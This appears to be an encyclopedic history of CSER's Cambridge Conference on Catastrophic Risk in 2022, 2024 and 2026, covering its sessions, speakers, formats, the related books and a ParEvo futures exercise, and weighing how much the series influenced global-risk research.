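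| Real catastrophes | SJ Beard on how a global catastrophe could unfold | Lara Mani on communication, with a workshop on scenario exercises | Lessons from Covid-19 and other disasters |
| Global solutions | Paul Ingram on how best to respond | Clarissa Rios Rojas on policy, with a workshop on linking scientists and policymakers | Implementing global solutions |

Kemp's method was horizon scanning, a structured way for experts to collect and rank emerging issues before they become pressing. In a bioengineering scan that CSER reported in 2020, 38 participants had listed 20 issues, including crops for changing climates and malicious uses of neurochemicals. Workshop participants used this and other scans to map future catastrophic biological risks. A scan can draw attention to a neglected problem, but it does not give the probability that the problem will become a catastrophe. Kemp therefore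 also discussed the strengths and limits of different forecasting methods and how to combine them.

### AI returns to the programme

Tina Park of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, gave a keynote on the challenges of inclusive practice in AI development. Park worked with communities affected by AI on how they could take part in research and design. According to CSER's *CCCR 2022* (2022), the session focused on ways of studying future AI risks that account for the many contexts in which people develop the technology.

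The speakers on the panel that followed took three approaches to the same problem. Jess Whittlestone, who had left CSER for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, spoke about exploring future risks analytically. Shahar Avin of CSER used role-play, in which people act out the decisions that companies or governments might face. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, discussed deep learning, scaling (training larger systems with more data and computing power) and alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its designers intend).

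These approaches suit different sources of danger. Role-play can show that two companies would cut corners when each fears the other is ahead, which examining the software would not show. But the players can only act out what they imagine a future system will do, so they still need technical work like Krueger's to judge what is plausible. Inclusion could bring in people who notice harms that a small group of specialists would miss, though it does not solve either problem directly.

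### Beard on real catastrophes

Beard's half-hour talk, "How a Global Catastrophe Could Unfold", opened the second day. According to CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2022* (2022), it was about why real catastrophes matter for thinking about existential risk, and how people can explore them through maps and stories. That one-sentence account does not specify whether the maps were geographical or diagrams of cause and effect, and the recordings in CSER's *Day 2* (2022) do not include the talk. The title does fit the view Beard had given in their podcast interview, that disaster is more likely to come from a chain of ordinary failures than from one enormous shock.

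Speakers spent the rest of the morning testing the value of studying real cases. CSER had complained that public discussion of disasters is often too narrow and leads to the wrong lessons. Robin Gorna, who had worked on AIDS since the 1980s, compared the responses to AIDS and Covid-19. Julius Weitzdörfer spoke on Fukushima, Jochem Rietveld on Covid-19, and Lalitha Sundaram on AIDS and other chronic diseases as global catastrophic risks. AIDS has killed tens of millions of people over four decades, which makes Sundaram's subject awkward for anyone who expects a catastrophe to be sudden. Beard and Weitzdörfer had also written a book together on injustice as a barrier to recovery from very large disasters, a subject that links this day to the 2020 justice session.

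### Fallbacks and seven-minute talks

Oliver Letwin closed the third day's talks with "Planning for Catastrophe: Why Resilience Equals Fallback". As a cabinet minister, Letwin had overseen the British government's planning for national emergencies, and CSER reports that the talk drew on this experience and on later work on risk. A fallback is a simpler system to use when the main one fails, such as radio sets for hospitals that lose their phones and internet. A government can prepare a fallback without predicting the cause of the failure, since the radios are equally useful after a cyberattack or a solar storm. But the equipment may sit unused for decades, and the cost of maintaining it is hard for a minister to defend at budget time. Jenty Kirsch-Wood, of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, gave the day's other keynote, on how the office was preparing for risks that spread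 from one system to another.

The first two afternoons also included 24 lightning talks of seven minutes each, all online. Ross Tieman spoke on a subject close to Letwin's, how digital control of critical infrastructure increases the risk of catastrophic failure. Three of the talks were about volcanoes. David Denkenberger discussed how to feed people after a catastrophe, and Alix Pham discussed how to feed them after one that suddenly reduces sunlight. Others covered the command of nuclear weapons, ecocide in international criminal law, deceptive AI, and islands as places where complex societies might survive.

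Aaron Tang asked whether cooling the planet by injecting particles into the upper atmosphere could be "a fate worse than warming", and Eamon Aloyo argued for funding research on how to remove the particles. Rumtin Sepasspour examined how relevant the field was to policy, and Matt Boyd wanted governments to start by including existential risks in their national risk assessments. That may be the most practical suggestion among the talks, because many governments already write such assessments.

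### Who ran the 2022 conference

The programme lists both Beard and Ingram as Academic Programme Manager. Bland, CSER's deputy director, spoke on the first morning after introductory remarks by Rees, and closed the event with reflections on the three days. This suggests that Bland was the senior host, though Bland may not have planned the conference. Neither the programme nor CSER (2022), the summary of the Centre's report for the months just before the conference, names a planner. Beard spoke at the 2022 conference, but how much of the planning Beard or Ingram did is unknown.

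### Invitation or open access

CSER had restricted the 2020 conference to invited participants "to allow for in-depth collaboration", and wanted to keep numbers low enough for discussion and networking. The meeting was online and could have admitted hundreds more listeners at little extra cost, so the limit reflected a deliberate choice rather than a lack of space. There is a good argument for that choice, since people are more willing to admit doubts or discuss unfinished work in a small group. Victoria Krakovna had told the 2016 conference that private discussion helped AI safety in this way. CSER published recordings afterwards, so outsiders could watch the talks but not join the discussion.

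Limiting the conference to CSER's own contacts would have contradicted its argument that a science of global risk must be open to diverse groups. Even a carefully compiled invitation list tends to reproduce the organisers' existing network. *Free to attend* (2022), an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, offered everyone online access and promised plenty of discussion on Discord, a chat platform. A reader who asked about coming in person was told that those places were full.

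The 2022 format was therefore a compromise between a limited group in Cambridge and an open audience online. Pablo Suarez, of the Red Cross, ran icebreakers on humour and existential risk for both. CSER's accounts give no attendance figures and do not report what the online audience thought, so it is hard to judge how well the two groups mixed. The offer of free access covered panels, lectures and lightning talks but did not mention the workshops. The workshops ran at the same time as the online lightning talks on the first two afternoons, which left the people in Cambridge free to work in smaller groups. There was a good reason to keep at least one workshop small, because a map of future biological catastrophes could also help someone trying to cause one.

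## The 2024 and 2026 conferences and the series' influence on research

CSER held the fifth Cambridge conference in person in the city centre on 17 and 18 September 2024. Unlike the online audience of 2022, participants paid a registration fee, and the tickets sold out. According to CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2024* (2024), earlier meetings had established a close network of researchers, and the Centre now wanted to enlarge it. It invited submissions from students, practitioners and policymakers as well as researchers. Each of the five sessions had one chair from CSER and one from outside.

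| Session | Co-chair from CSER | Co-chair from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging technical and scientific challenges | Lalitha Sundaram | Nina Desai, Global Health Visions |
| Systemic risk | Constantin Arnscheidt | Pia-Johanna Schweizer, Research Institute for Sustainability, Potsdam |
| Risk reduction, response and resilience | Lara Mani | Jenty Kirsch-Wood, UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction |
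| Intergovernmental governance | Ken Mbeva | Pamla Gopaul, African Union Development Agency |
| What history can teach the field | Matthew Connelly | Julia Irwin, Louisiana State University |

The full programme, which CSER (2024) published under the same title, has 25 talks in these sessions. Only two of the speakers, Freya Jephcott and Catherine Rhodes, are listed under CSER, whereas in 2022 the Centre's staff ran every workshop. Mami Mizutori, a former head of the UN's disaster risk office, gave the keynote, "Are we doing a better job to stay safe and alive?"

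CSER set each session a question. It asked what research on global catastrophes and research on systemic risk, which spreads through connections between systems, could learn from each other, since few people had worked on both. It also asked how governments could include global catastrophes in their ordinary disaster plans, and how international institutions create such risks as well as reduce them. For the history session, CSER acknowledged that the field had mostly relied on "big history" over extremely long periods, and asked for closer studies. Pierre Purseigle spoke on cities hit by war and disaster in the early twentieth century, and Lukas Schemper on a century of intergovernmental work on natural hazards.

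### AI agents and derailed climate policy

Rafael Kaufmann and Thomas Kopinski, of the Gaia Consortium, proposed a quantitative framework for the risks and governance of "complex AI-human systems", in which AI agents and people act together. Such a system can fail even when every part works as intended. For example, several trading programs that each prudently sell when prices fall can together turn a small fall into a crash, and testing any one program would not reveal this. Quantifying the risk would let people compare different arrangements, but it is hard to estimate how the agents will respond to one another, particularly in combinations that nobody has tried.

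Laurie Laybourn, of Chatham House and the University of Exeter, spoke on "derailment risk", the danger that the consequences of the climate and nature crisis will hinder efforts to address its causes. A government that has to rebuild after floods every year may have less money and attention for cutting emissions. Emissions then stay high, and the floods get worse. This feedback works through budgets and elections, so a model of the atmosphere alone would leave it out. Disasters could also have the opposite effect by persuading voters to support faster cuts, and the stronger effect probably differs between countries.

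No session was devoted to AI, but nine of the 30 posters were about AI or autonomous weapons, including Risto Uuk's classification of systemic risks from general-purpose AI. Only two of the 25 talks had AI in the title. In one of them, Rafael Andersson Lipcsey asked whether the spread of AI in the Global South would be a curse or a blessing.

On the second afternoon, Connelly, by then CSER's director, joined Rhodes and Anders Sandberg for a panel called "A Recent History of the Field". Beard had co-written two histories of the field, one with Émile P. Torres and one with Rachel Bronson, but was not on the panel. Beard's name does not appear anywhere on the programme, though they may still have attended or helped behind the scenes. The last page of the programme advertised *An Anthology of Global Risk*, which Beard had edited with Tom Hobson, without naming either editor.

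### Governance in 2026

CSER scheduled the sixth conference for 17 and 18 September 2026 at Magdalene College. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk (CCCR), 17-18 September 2026* (2026) gives the conference's focus as "the governance challenges shaping tomorrow's world", with sessions on climate breakdown, technology and AI, and health security. Standard places cost £120 and student places £60.

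The call for posters published by C2D3, Cambridge's centre for data-driven research, has a slightly different list: catastrophic climate risk, AI and emerging technologies, geopolitics and nuclear weapons, and pandemic preparedness (*CSER's Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk*, 2026). Everyone with an accepted poster would also give a five-minute talk, and CSER offered a few bursaries to people who could not afford to come.

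These themes divide the subject by hazard, much as the 2016 programme did. The conferences in between had mostly divided it in other ways. Governance is a topic the separate groups can discuss with each other. For instance, nuclear treaty negotiators have decades of experience with inspections, and people who want rules for AI need a way to check compliance, though warheads are much easier to count than copies of a program.

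Web searches in December 2026 found these announcements but no final programme or report, so it is unclear who spoke in 2026 or whether Beard took part.

### *The Era of Global Risk*

Beard edited this 2023 book with Martin Rees, Catherine Richards and Clarissa Rios Rojas. They describe it as the first interdisciplinary survey of the subject since *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited in 2008, and they wanted educated non-specialists to be able to follow it. They write in the acknowledgements that many of the chapters "grew out of panel discussions" at the 2020 conference. They don't specify which chapters, but each of the seven sessions has a likely counterpart in the book.

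| 2020 session | Chapter in 2023 | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Pioneers before 2000 | History of existential risk, by Beard and Bronson | Subject |
| 50/50 | Biosecurity, by Warmbrod, Leins and Connell | Connell spoke |
| Global justice | "Beyond 'Error and Terror'", by Jones | Subject |
| Are we nearly there yet? | Including everyone, by Wells-Jensen and Beard | Wells-Jensen spoke |
| Threats without enemies | Natural risks, by Mani, Erwin and Johnson | Erwin and Johnson spoke |
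| Governing science | Science governance, by Sundaram | Subject |
| Environmental collapse | Ecological breakdown, by Kemp | Subject |

The other three chapters, on models of societal collapse, AI safety and military AI, have no obvious counterpart.

In the acknowledgements, the editors also thank Mani, Rhodes and Annie Bacon for "helping to organise" the 2020 conference, which implies that somebody else was in charge. Beard is a plausible candidate, but the editors do not name anyone.

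Sheri Wells-Jensen and Beard argue against the idea that only the most able people can understand and reduce such large risks. In their view, disabled people are experts in vulnerability and adaptation because they have had to practise both. The chapter applies this to horizon scanning, space colonisation and bioethics. The argument is most convincing for practical planning. Someone who relies on a ventilator at home, for example, has probably thought harder about power cuts than most emergency planners have. This experience does not help much in estimating the frequency of hazards such as asteroid strikes.

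Several other authors also moved attention from hazards to the societies they strike. Mani, Erwin and Johnson think the risk from volcanoes and asteroids is growing because society is becoming larger and more complex. Luke Kemp calls climate change a "tragedy of the elite". The usual phrase, "tragedy of the commons", describes a resource that everyone overuses because nobody owns it. Kemp argues that global injustice gives a small number of people the power to do great harm and a reason to do it.

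In *Afterword*, Beard (2023) fits the chapters into a history of the field in three waves. In the first decade of the century, most researchers were committed to utilitarianism, transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits) and Bayesian reasoning. In the second decade, the field gained money, new centres such as CSER and a desire to reach more people, and these shared assumptions weakened. In the third wave, researchers study what drives existential risk as a whole, including injustice and weak institutions, and no longer take each risk separately. Beard is describing a movement they belong to, and they acknowledge that others see the history differently. In their introduction, the editors are less cheerful about the field's growing diversity and warn of a split between people who work on environmental risks and people who work on technology.

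### *An Anthology of Global Risk*

The second book, *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), came out on 3 September, two weeks before the conference. It complements the first by collecting original research from people in and around CSER. Beard and Hobson (2024) begin their introduction with the ancient story of the flood, in which a god warns one man, who builds a boat and saves his family and some animals. They think the story still influences how people imagine catastrophe, as a single event from outside that a few people survive because they knew exactly what was coming. The editors would rather prevent disasters, and give more people the power to do so, than prepare refuges for "elite latter-day Noahs".

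One chapter on volcanoes illustrates the alternative. It maps active volcanoes against the places where trade, manufacturing and transport are concentrated. It concludes that even a fairly small eruption in the wrong place could cause global harm, a risk that an expert who ranked volcanoes only by explosive power would miss.

Several of the anthology's chapters are connected with the conferences, including the boring apocalypses paper from the 2016 conference and the review of methods that grew out of Beard's 2018 talk. A chapter on cooling the planet has the same main title as Aaron Tang's 2022 lightning talk, though the shared title does not show which came first. In one case the research certainly came before the conference, because Kemp's 2022 workshop used the results of CSER's earlier bioengineering scan, which the anthology reprints.

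The editors also included criticism of their own field. In "Democratising Risk", Carla Zoe Cremer and Kemp attack the field's original approach, which they call techno-utopian, as elitist and limited in its methods. They want more democratic participation and more openness about researchers' values. Kemp worked at CSER, so the criticism comes partly from an insider, and it supports the broader approach that Beard favours.

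### Ten researchers imagine their field's future

After the 2022 conference, some visitors stayed in Cambridge for an intensive programme, and Beard ran an exercise in which ten of them, mostly early in their careers, wrote stories about the future of research on global risk. *ParEvo* (Davies, Hobson and colleagues, 2023) dates the exercise to May 2022, but CSER gives April. *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (Beard, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) almost certainly grew out of this follow-up rather than a conference session, since the subject and method are the same and Beard led both. Eight of the paper's fourteen authors, including Beard, are on the 2022 programme.

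The method, ParEvo, is an online tool that evaluation consultant Rick Davies designed in 2019 and modelled on evolution. The facilitator writes an opening paragraph, and each participant adds what happens next, anonymously and without seeing the others' work. Everyone then reads all the new paragraphs and chooses one to continue, which may be somebody else's. A story splits into branches if several people continue it and ends if nobody does. The aim is to produce a range of futures worth thinking about, not to predict the most likely one.

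Beard's group went through eight rounds and wrote 77 of a possible 80 paragraphs, about 11,500 words. Nine storylines survived and 25 died out. By the fourth round the stories had become so similar that Beard worried only one of the original openings would survive and considered giving stricter instructions, but decided against it. The variety recovered on its own, though all the surviving stories descended from just two of the first-round paragraphs.

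Participants then judged which futures were most and least likely, and which were most and least desirable. They disagreed sharply, and some chose as most likely a story that others thought least likely. They also disagreed widely about how optimistic the stories were, but agreed more about how realistic they were. When sorting the stories into two groups, three participants separated futures in which civil society drives change from those in which governments and politicians do.

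Davies and colleagues also examined which themes helped a story to survive. No theme guaranteed survival, but the best predictor in their model was the presence of individual researchers as agents of change. The participants were researchers themselves, so they may have overestimated how much people like them can do. Or perhaps a story about a person is easier to continue than one about an institution.

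Beard and their co-authors believe this was the first time the community had used such techniques on its own future, although it often recommends them to others. They concluded that the community needs ways to resolve conflicts, better plans for how its research might affect the risks themselves, and more thought about what it wants to achieve and how it would recognise progress. Ten people whom CSER had already brought to Cambridge cannot speak for the whole field, but the last recommendation is still a good one, and it returns to the problem of evaluation that the 2018 conference had taken up. In *Enabling the Participatory Exploration of Alternative Futures With ParEvo*, a chapter of the anthology, Davies, Beard and colleagues (2024) report that many participants enjoyed CSER's two main exercises.

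Beard's book, *Existential Hope* (2025), takes its title from an idea they were already working on by the 2022 conference. The conference programme, CSER's *CCCR 2022 booklet* (2022), describes Beard as building hope in "safe, joyous, and inclusive futures for human beings on planet earth". The word "inclusive" connects this hope with collective work on risk. Beard's chapter with Wells-Jensen and the anthology's introduction both treat safety as something many people have to create together.

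### Influence on the research agenda

Publications are the best evidence that the conferences influenced research. *The Era of Global Risk* attributes many of its chapters to the 2020 meeting, and the 2016 meeting had already led to a special issue of *Futures*. When CSER announced the 2024 programme, it linked the book to the network behind its conferences.

Some themes also returned. Liu and colleagues discussed slow disasters in 2016, Karin Kuhlemann warned of "creeping normalcy" in 2018, and in 2024 Jephcott spoke on why people in public health struggle to perceive slow-moving threats. Kirsch-Wood, who gave a 2022 keynote on the UN's preparations, co-chaired the 2024 session on including global catastrophes in mainstream disaster planning. Matt Boyd, who had spoken on national risk assessments in 2022, came back to assess how well New Zealand would cope with a nuclear war elsewhere.

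A returning theme is weaker evidence of influence than an acknowledgement, because people tend to give talks on whatever they already study. For example, Juan García Martínez spoke in 2024 on foods that could prevent famine after a nuclear winter, and his title ended with "one decade later", a period that began before CSER held its first conference.

The themes also followed CSER's grants. The 2022 workshops matched the three strands CSER had described for its project A Science of Global Risk. This was not a coincidence, since CSER had recruited Mani in early 2020 to work on communication for the project, and Mani ran the communication workshop two years later. The same foundation funded the project and the book *The Era of Global Risk*, so the grant may explain both the conference themes and the book.

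Many of the same people were also involved at each stage. In the 2022 call for lightning talks (*CFP*), Beard invited researchers to present their work to the rest of the community, and signed as Academic Programme Manager. This is clear evidence that Beard helped to recruit speakers, though not that they chose among the applicants. Beard then led the exercise with the visitors and edited both books. Someone in that position can put a good idea from a talk into a book, but can also encourage speakers whose ideas they already like, and the published results would look much the same. Testimony from researchers who changed direction because of something they heard in Cambridge would be better evidence of the series' influence.

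Other organisations also hosted events. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Stanford Existential Risks Conference* offered academics and professionals in the field talks, discussions and a chance to find collaborators. In April 2026 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (2026) held a symposium on emerging technologies, particularly their governance, five months before CSER planned to cover the same subject. ARC's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit* (2026), on catastrophic climate risk, was due to start in Reykjavík less than four weeks after the Cambridge conference. Organisers who choose similar themes in the same year are probably responding to the same events.

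There is therefore good evidence that the conferences led to publications and kept a network together, but weaker evidence that they determined what the field studies.

*Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (Baum, 2020) is one response from outside CSER to the review of methods by Beard, Rowe and Fox, and it builds on their evaluation. Seth Baum, who had spoken at the 2018 conference, considered the evaluation useful but warned that better estimates would need large investments, that rigorous methods are often less accessible, and that an analysis should help somebody make a decision. The point about investment also applies to CSER's broad approach, though Baum was not judging that approach as a whole. A centre that studies volcanoes, pandemics, injustice and AI has fewer resources for a careful estimate of any one of them.
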